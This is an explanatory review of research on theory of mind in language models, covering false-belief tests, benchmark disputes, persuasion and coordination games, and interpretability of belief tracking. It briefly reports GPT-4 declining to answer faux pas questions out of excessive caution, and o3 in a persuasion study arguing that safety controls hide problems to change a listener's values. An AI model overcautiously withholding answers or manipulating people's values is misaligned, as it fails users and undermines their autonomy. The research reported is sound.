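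The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. A doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, where it really is, and where it was at the start. The last two questions are controls, because a child who says that Sally will look in the box may have trouble with beliefs or may just have lost track of the story. Every child answered the controls correctly. On the question about Sally's belief, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right, but only 4 of 20 autistic children were.

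In 1985, Perner and Wimmer extended this work to second-order belief, or what one person thinks another person thinks. In their test, John and Mary are in the park, where a man is selling ice cream from a van. Mary goes home to fetch money, and the man tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, the man meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. Later John hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream, and the question is where he thinks she has gone. The correct answer is the park, because John thinks Mary believes the van is still there. Anyone who keeps track only of the van, or only of what Mary believes, will say the church. Children usually begin to get this right at about six or seven.

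### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several language models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. For davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski suggested that this ability, which nobody had designed into the models, may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, since text is full of characters who believe different things.

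In one of the tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. The model then has to complete one sentence about what Sam will see when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she believes it contains (chocolate). The story mentions both words equally often, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the more frequent one.

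Ullman (2023) soon showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that this success was fragile. Ullman gave GPT-3.5 versions of Kosinski's stories with small changes, each of which should have changed the answer. For the sentence about Sam's belief, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 predicted with 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was in the basket. An accidental double space in the transparent-bag story changed the model's answer for one sentence.

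Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The comparison works only if the failures concern the ability being tested. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step to find out where models went wrong. The models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference depends partly on knowledge of transparent materials, but working out what someone knows from what they see is also a basic part of theory of mind, so the errors still count against the models.

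Kosinski revised the battery twice during 2023 and added controls. In the final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each false-belief story comes with three others in which the character's belief should be true. As the table shows, two crude rules that involve no reasoning about Sam's situation give the right answer to the original story, but each gets at least one control wrong.

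| Version of the story | What Sam should think | "People believe labels" | "People are always wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam only reads the false label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Sam looks inside first | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |

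Swapping "popcorn" and "chocolate" throughout gives four more stories, which help detect a model that simply favors one of the words. Each of the eight stories has one question about the contents and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 correctly. Davinci-003 solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski describes as the level of six-year-olds.

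Both the fall from 93% to 20% and the comparison with children need qualification. A task counts as solved only if all 16 answers are correct, so a model that answered each question correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would solve about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶). With a probability of 0.98, it would solve about 72%. These estimates are rough because real errors tend to cluster, but they show that all-or-nothing scoring can turn a modest difference in reliability into a huge difference in the score. The results for six-year-olds come from past studies, not from children who took the same battery.

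### When the people taking the test are real

Ullman had assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people as well as to the models. The GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept that people find some alterations hard, but note that the models did significantly worse than people.

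This reply weakens Ullman's conclusion without overturning it. People have a theory of mind, so if they can fail an item, failing it does not prove that a model has none. Hu and colleagues explain that altered stories make extra demands, such as remembering more details or reasoning about materials. Their wording can also mislead. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, readers following Grice's maxim of quantity may wonder why the writer included this detail and conclude that the label must be important. This problem would not arise if Sam were a doll on a table, because the audience would not need to be told.

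A fair control has to separate these demands from the ability being tested. For the transparent bag, an experimenter could first leave the label out of the story and ask whether someone standing in front of the bag can tell what it holds. Another version could replace the sentence about clear plastic with an equally long one about thick blue paper, so that Sam would still have a false belief. A model that passed both and still failed the transparent version would probably have trouble working out what Sam believes from what she sees. The evidence would be stronger if a group of people passed all three. Hu and colleagues recommend this general approach of describing the extra demands, adding conditions that test for them, and measuring how people do instead of assuming that they would score 100%.

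The altered stories were a side experiment for Strachan and colleagues. Their main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with about 50 people per test on five kinds of test, including false belief, irony, hints and faux pas. They wrote new items for each published test in case the old ones were in the models' training data. On ordinary false-belief stories, both people and models scored close to 100% on old and new items. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and a set of stories about things like lies and misunderstandings. It did worse than people on faux pas, where Llama 2 surprisingly outscored both people and the GPT models.

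In a typical faux pas story, Lisa visits her friend Jill and calls her curtains horrible, when Jill has only just put them up. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that it could not tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time, so its low score had come from excessive caution. They then wrote versions in which the speaker's words implied that she did know, and others that gave no clue either way. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers. Llama 2 gave similar answers to both, which suggests that its high score came mainly from a bias towards answering "no", which was always correct in the original test.

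### Items seen in training

Rewording test questions keeps a model from relying on memorised answers, but it helps less if the model has seen hundreds of stories with the same plot, in which somebody leaves, an object is moved and the person returns. Kosinski had a research assistant write new stories in August 2021, and the models tested had training data from before September of that year, so they are unlikely to have seen those exact stories. They may still have learned the plot from versions of the Sally and Anne story, which had been in textbooks for decades.

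Hu and colleagues describe a further problem, "training away", in which companies update a closed model on the items that people have used to expose its mistakes. They compare this to a multiplication program that looks up every answer in a table and adds a new entry whenever it gets one wrong, so that its score keeps rising without it ever learning to multiply. They suggest testing openly available models, which stay the same after release. Ullman anticipated the problem in 2023, when he admitted that publishing the eight alterations would probably make them less useful to later researchers.

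In December 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced ExploreToM, a program that assembles stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret, and searches for combinations that a given model is likely to get wrong. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o scored as low as 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Because the program looks for failures, these scores show that hard stories are easy to find, but they don't show that models fail most of the time. Some of the difficulty also came from tracking where things were, which doesn't require reasoning about minds. Training a model on the generated stories raised its score on ToMi, an older false-belief benchmark, by 27 points. The model may have learned to follow beliefs better, or it may have learned how such stories usually go.

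Ordinary knowledge of the world can also provide cues. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen before Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Researchers can control for this by measuring how predictable each answer is from the words alone. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* discusses an experiment in which Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to test whether word statistics could account for people's answers to false-belief stories. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 struggled to match or explain those answers. Researchers could apply the same check to the benchmarks and drop any item that a simple model of word frequencies can solve.

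### Results from 2025 and 2026

False-belief stories dominated this research for years. Most of the 58 papers covered by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) used false-belief tests, and GPT models were the usual subjects. Newer studies add more layers of belief, more kinds of mental state, and games in which the model takes part.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and a group of adults on newly written stories with up to six layers of thoughts about thoughts. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and did better than adults at the sixth layer, and Flan-PaLM came close to the adult level. The study appeared in January 2026, but both models date from 2023 or earlier. The sixth layer also may not test social understanding. Few people need to work out what A thinks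 B wants C to believe D knows about E, and a person who gets lost may be running out of working memory. This is less of a difficulty for a model that can reread the text.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It turns 46 types of task, most of them from psychology, into 8,513 items, which pair short scenes with multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The team tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Accuracy rose from around 50% for the Llama 2 models to over 80% for the best models of late 2025. On task types that earlier benchmarks had used, average accuracy on most questions was between 90% and 100%, so those tests are no longer useful for comparing good models. Questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language were also mostly easy.

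Median accuracy on questions about what someone else can see was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that something in the questions pulled the models towards a particular wrong option, perhaps the scene as the narrator sees it. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on the see-know task, which asks whether someone knows something, given what they could perceive. Across all the models, second-order beliefs were about 15% harder than first-order ones.

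Tong and colleagues' human measure is how often two trained annotators independently chose the same answer, which was 100% of the time for the perception tasks. This shows that the questions were clear to people who had studied the task type, but not what an average adult would score, because the finished test was not given to a separate group of people. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the items, and the team revised or discarded those on which GPT-5.1's answer differed from the annotators', so the test may slightly favour that model. However, the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Reasoning step by step first helped on Fei and Zhao's scenarios and might help here too, especially with working out what is visible from the far side of a table.

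*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve models on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks, including part of CogToM. It focused on Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and gives a probability for each, but also included ordinary language models. Oddly, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%, higher than GPT-5.6 Luna (70.9%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (65.4%).

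Three years of progress probably made some difference to this ability. The benchmarks differ a great deal. GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-3.5 by 9 points on Hi-ToM, which covers higher-order beliefs and offers 15 options per question, but scored lower than GPT-3.5 on others, including FANToM, which tests whether a model can track who knows what after someone has missed part of a conversation. Flaws in the questions may also limit how much a better model can gain. Chung and colleagues removed 50 items from one benchmark because the stories left out the event that the answer depended on. They scored models against the benchmarks' answer keys, so their figures do not show how well people would do on the same 11,117 questions. Without a human score for comparison, it is unclear whether 71% is a poor score or close to the best that these questions allow.

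### What the tests measure in a machine

Kosinski posed a dilemma: if models pass the standard tests, then either they have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it, in which case psychologists should worry too. Ullman rejects this choice because a test can be valid for children and not for machines, since psychologists already have good reason to think that children's minds work in broadly similar ways. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal is thought to recognise itself if it touches a mark on its own forehead after seeing the mark in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals.

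Some researchers trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having a theory of mind." Under the first, a model has one if its answers match people's. Under the second, it must also reach those answers by similar computations, perhaps something like the inverse planning described by Baker and colleagues. Most of the positive evidence concerns answers, while most of the negative evidence uses altered stories to argue that the computations differ, so both sides could be right.

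The false-belief test may measure something different in a language model than in a person. Strachan and colleagues point out that people have to set aside what they know about where the object is. A language model has no view of the room to set aside, so the part that makes the test hard for a four-year-old may be missing. Models also acquire abilities in a different order. Tong and colleagues arranged six tasks in the order children master them, from recognising that others like different foods to understanding hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%, so it did worst on the task children master first. A child who passes a late task has probably mastered the earlier ones, but this model did well on the late tasks without having mastered the early ones.

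Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, propose borrowing methods from animal research, where scientists have spent decades ruling out simpler explanations. In particular, they ask for controls against associative learning, in which a system connects cues with outcomes without representing anyone's mind. No single experiment would be decisive, so several kinds of evidence would be needed, including evidence about what happens inside a model. For example, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components that respond to outdated photographs as well as to outdated beliefs.

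Another kind of test examines behaviour over many rounds of a game. It measures functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to another's mind, rather than literal theory of mind, which is tested by answering questions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with 251 people on two games. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee gains by shirking only if the employer does not inspect. The employer was a computer program that tracked the employee's habits and took account of how its own moves would influence them, so a predictable employee did badly.

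GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 earned much less. Without further instructions, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing, it earned about as much as people. The same instruction helped Gemini, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher payoff doesn't by itself show better theory of mind. Varying its moves may be enough to raise a model's payoff.

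People and language models played repeated rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest did not try to anticipate the player, while the most advanced accounted for the player trying to anticipate it. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse, and GPT-5 improved. GPT-5 also did better than people against all three. However, it had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had no record and three seconds per move. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving both the same history would make the comparison stronger.

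They collected data from the models between August and October 2025, and only GPT-5 and DeepSeek played rock-paper-scissors. Neither they, nor Tong and colleagues, nor Chung and colleagues tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model. The weaknesses in perception and second-order belief were therefore found in models from 2025 and earlier, and it is unknown whether the strongest models of late 2026 share them.

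## Do AI systems use what they infer about other minds when they act?

GPT-4.1 did much better in the inspection game once researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. People seldom need that kind of instruction. Someone who realises that the woman will look for her keys in the drawer will usually tell her they are on the hook.

Psychologists can mostly assume that people who predict what others will do also use those predictions when they act. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers cannot assume this of language models. They also argue that most theory of mind benchmarks are broken because they test only prediction, or literal theory of mind. They introduced the concept of functional theory of mind to describe adapting behavior to those predictions, which the benchmarks do not test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),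 a survey, calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

### Predicting a move without answering it

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not giving the best reply to its actual partner:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right)$$

T is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round t, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned in that round.

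In their simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who spots the pattern can score 1 per round, while a player who moves at random averages 0 and so has a regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) of 1 per round. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model to predict the partner's next move. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the moves correctly, but its regret was 0.971 per round, barely better than random play. If it had always played the move that beats its prediction, its regret would have been 0.048.

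Many of the models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but against one who always plays rock, it wins less often than always playing paper.

Giving the model a prediction of its partner's move helped but did not solve the problem. Mixtral 8x7B's regret fell from 0.881 with a plain question-and-answer prompt to 0.643 when the prompt included its own forecast of the partner's move. Always playing the best reply to those forecasts would have reduced it to 0.119. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.238 when the prompt stated the partner's actual next move. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.083 without such help. Choosing paper when rock is coming requires no social insight, so part of the failure has little to do with understanding other minds. Riemer and colleagues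 connect it to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

A smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was just 0.074, but when asked to predict its partner's moves, it was right only 63.7% of the time. Against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depended on the model's own, its regret rose to 0.906.

A prediction test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model will play. Low regret is also limited evidence of theory of mind, because a partner that always plays rock has no beliefs to infer, and anyone who follows the rule "beat whatever came last" will do almost perfectly against it. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and define functional theory of mind so that it does not require an explicit model of anyone's mind.

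### From what someone knows to what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap can appear between one question and the next. The test has 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack an important piece of information, such as Mary, who takes a can of moldy Pringles to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions. For this one, they are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report the mold, and whether paying was reasonable. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

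| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15.3% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows instead of what she knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the toolbox held a snake, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour would know about the snake.

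The design of the test may exaggerate the gap. Since every story is about someone who is unaware, the right answer to the first question is always "no", and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tends to give negative answers whenever a story mentions danger would do well on the first question and very badly on the third. A similar bias raised Llama 2's score on the faux pas test.

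Even so, bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. With the same reminder, GPT-4o's judgement score rose only from 15.3% to 42.2%. Claude could draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance, but often did not until the prompt mentioned that ignorance.

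Gu and colleagues later added newer models, and the results did not improve steadily. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after DeepSeek-R1 and almost a year after o1-preview, but did worse than both on behaviour and judgement.

### Finding out what someone believes in order to change it

In SimpleToM, the model only observes. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) makes it a participant in a game called MindGames. The game tests planning theory of mind, the ability to work out how to change someone's mental state so that they will act differently.

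A persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener is missing four of them. Suppose the listener dislikes fast development, likes public trust and initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the listener will switch to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases trust, the listener will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the first two facts and withhold the other two.

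The listener is a program that always picks the best proposal given its values and what it has been told. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it. Someone who revealed six facts at random, possibly repeating some, would avoid both harmful facts with a probability of about 0.22. Having avoided them, they would reveal both useful ones with a probability of about 0.34. The product, 7.5%, is the highest success rate that random disclosure can achieve.

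Moore and colleagues ran two versions of a persuasion task. When the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. When the persuader had to find this out by asking, people succeeded 29% of the time, while o1-preview did significantly worse than people and not reliably better than chance.

The main reason was that o1-preview did not ask enough. It revealed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and often went on without learning what the listener wanted. It won 60% of games when shown an example of a successful game, and 80% when made to choose on each turn between asking and revealing. Each variant covered only 20 games, but the differences are large. These results suggest that o1-preview could plan around a listener's beliefs but tended not to find out what they were. Simply hinting that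 it might want to ask questions was not enough to fix this.

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, o3, still won far more games when it could see the listener's mental state (65%) than when it could not (6%). When that state was hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions, not far below the human average of 6.1, but it revealed 5.3 facts where people revealed 2.5. This suggests that o3 made less use of the answers in choosing what to say next.

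Moore and colleagues interpret this as a difference in kind. They argue that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies. They acknowledge that weak planning over several steps, or a poor fit with such an unhelpful conversational partner, could produce the same results. o1-preview's success in the more structured game favours these narrower explanations, at least for that model.

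### Arranging what other people see

People also change beliefs without speaking, for instance by hiding a present before the children come home. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turned the Sally-Anne test into a task of this kind by asking the model to give Sally a false belief, rather than to say where she will look.

One goal is that Olivia should believe the laptop is in the break room while it is really in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The solution takes three steps:

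1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve what one person believes about another's belief. For every task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal comes true, with questions about it. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in each version. People did only the action version.

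| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | 55% |

The first three models did much worse when they had to act than when they answered questions about the same beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, and its failures on the questions did little to predict how it would act. It passed the action version of 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and of 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks presented as actions. If so, a question-and-answer benchmark could underestimate such a model.

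The comparison with people is less reliable. The 40 participants dragged figures around a screen because their scores on a text version had been unexpectedly low, and only one person attempted each task. People's results also varied less than GPT-5's across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception.

GPT-5's success here is compatible with o3's failure in the hidden version of MindGames, where most of the task is discovering what the other party believes. Olivia goes wherever the model sends her, has no wishes of her own and believes exactly what she has seen, so the model can derive her beliefs from a rule about who was in which room.

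### Coordinating with a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used Schelling points to test whether models take account of what a partner does not know. A Schelling point, named after Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose because each expects the other to choose it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both head for the big clock.

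One copy of a model plays a tailor and another plays a surgeon. Without communicating, they must pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- **Both know each other's profession.** They should pick "stitches", which fits both.
- **Only the tailor knows.** The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing and will probably pick "scalpel". The tailor should foresee this and pick it too.
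- **Neither knows.** A word linked to one profession would be a poor bet, so they should pick "bicycle".

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time in the second situation and almost always failed in the third without that prompt. In the second situation, the tailor tended to overlook what the surgeon didn't know. In the third, at least one player usually chose the word for its own profession. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly in their reasoning and still failed to coordinate.

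Each model played only ten games for each combination of situation and prompt. No people played, so it is unclear how hard the game is. The expected answer in the third situation is also debatable, because a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might reasonably guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". The second situation is better evidence, because the right choice depends directly on noticing what the partner does not know.

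*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes coordination harder by placing teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send a limited number of messages. If one agent puts a bowl on a table that its partner cannot see, it may have to use one of its messages to tell the partner. The team succeeds if the objects end up in the right state. At the end, the researchers also ask the agents what their partners know. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, to rule out failures caused by clumsy navigation.

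None of the seven models solved any of the 150 hard tasks in all three runs, although on average they correctly answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge. Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of failures and traced 93% of them to problems such as withholding information a partner needed or ignoring what a partner could not do.

The zero is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model that succeeds in one run out of fifteen will hardly ever succeed three times in a row. Gemini Pro, for example, completed 6.7% of the hard tasks in an average run and answered 63.3% of the questions, which is still a wide gap. But the hard tasks were generated largely from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, the same model completed 39.2% and answered only 27.5% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both, while o3 completed 12.5% and answered 34.2%. EnactToM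 therefore shows that models often coordinate badly, but not that they generally know more about their partners than they use.

### What persuasion reveals about the listener

Models' success at persuading people is surprising if they are so poor at finding out what others believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A persuader may succeed by understanding the listener, but a model has also learned an enormous number of facts and arguments from text, some of which would work on almost anybody.

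In their 2026 study, Moore and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by replacing the program in MindGames with people. In one experiment, the listeners had to choose according to values the researchers assigned. When the listener's mental state was hidden, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 6% against the program, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time, which was not significantly different from o3's rate.

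The researchers then calculated that the program would have accepted the persuader's choice after only 2% of these conversations, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the persuasion had therefore not come from revealing the right two facts. Some of it was probably courtesy, since people sometimes accepted the persuader's choice when they liked both options equally, whereas the program always kept its first preference in a tie. People also volunteered what they wanted, so the persuader had less need to ask.

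In a further experiment, the listeners used their own values, so the persuader could try to change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 seemed to argue that tight safety controls often hide problems, which might make a listener value such controls less. When the listener's views were hidden, o3 succeeded 43% of the time and human persuaders 37%. When the persuader could see the listener's survey answers, the rates were 94% and 54%.

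This last result suggests that o3 can use information it is given about a listener. However, the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference between o3's two scores was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Together, the experiments show that o3 can persuade people without first working out what they believe. Human persuaders often did the same, though the earlier game showed that some people can plan around a listener's beliefs when nothing else works.

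A more direct test of whether a model uses information about a listener would vary only that information and keep the arguments available to the model the same. The model could interview each participant about a policy and then write an argument to change their mind. For half of the participants, the researchers would secretly replace the interview with one from someone who had different beliefs and values. If the mismatched arguments worked almost as well as the others, general arguments would explain most of the persuasion, but if they worked much worse, the model must have been using the information about the listener.

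Even a large drop would not show how the model used the interview. It might have worked out how a new fact would change that person's decision, or it might have learned that people who mention their children respond to arguments about schools. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by assigning listeners unusual combinations of beliefs and values, as MindGames does, so that familiar associations would help little.

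## What happens inside a language model when it tracks a belief?

Researchers can examine the calculations inside open-weight models to find out whether the models track what a character saw or only recognise a familiar plot.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Researchers call the resulting numbers activations. Components of the layers called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine which token comes next.

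### Reading activations and changing them

Probing means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's activations, such as whether a character in a story believes a certain statement. Researchers run the model on many stories, record its activations, and label each recording with the correct answer. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the activations contain information about the character's belief.

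However, the model may not use this information. To find out whether it does, researchers need a causal intervention. They change some of the model's activations while it is running, keep the input the same, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. Probes classified statements about the pitcher as true or false, first in reality and then according to Noor. Many attention heads carried enough information to classify the statements about reality. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues describe the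 representation of reality as the model's own belief, although it could just record what is true in the story.

They then pushed the activations in various directions. Pushing along the direction that the probe associated with a statement being true for the character barely changed answers to false-belief questions, even though the probe could read the character's belief from the activations. Pushing towards "true for the character but false in reality" raised accuracy on these questions from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing in a random direction made no difference. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. In that model, the push seems mainly to have made it favour the outdated belief. The study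 showed that these activations influence answers, but not how a model works out what Noor believes.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process from story to answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model reaches the answer in four steps:

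1. It marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a mark meaning "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one meaning "second". Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's ID and the cup's ID next to the ID of the coffee itself, which binds the three together. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer at the word "beer".
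3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries copies of their IDs to the final token. These match the pair stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves the ID stored with them, which means "second drink".
4. It uses that ID to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks, in which the model stores information at an earlier token and retrieves it at a later token where it is needed. If the question were what Bob believes the cup contains, the IDs would be "first character, second container". That pair matches neither drink, and the right answer is "unknown".

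The matching relies on the standard attention formula:

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{t \to s}$ is how strongly token t draws on an earlier token s. The model computes the query $q_t$ from the activations at t and the key $k_s$ from those at s. Each is a list of d numbers, and their dot product is large when the lists line up. In a lookback, one copy of the IDs shapes the query and the other shapes the key. If the fraction is 5 higher for "coffee" than for "beer", the final token draws on "coffee" about 148 times as strongly.

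To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story with new drinks, in which Carla and her cup came first, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the final token from this run into the original run. When they copied them after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, the answer was consistently "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations evidently encoded "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. A model that only matched each story to a likely answer would not be expected to produce "beer".

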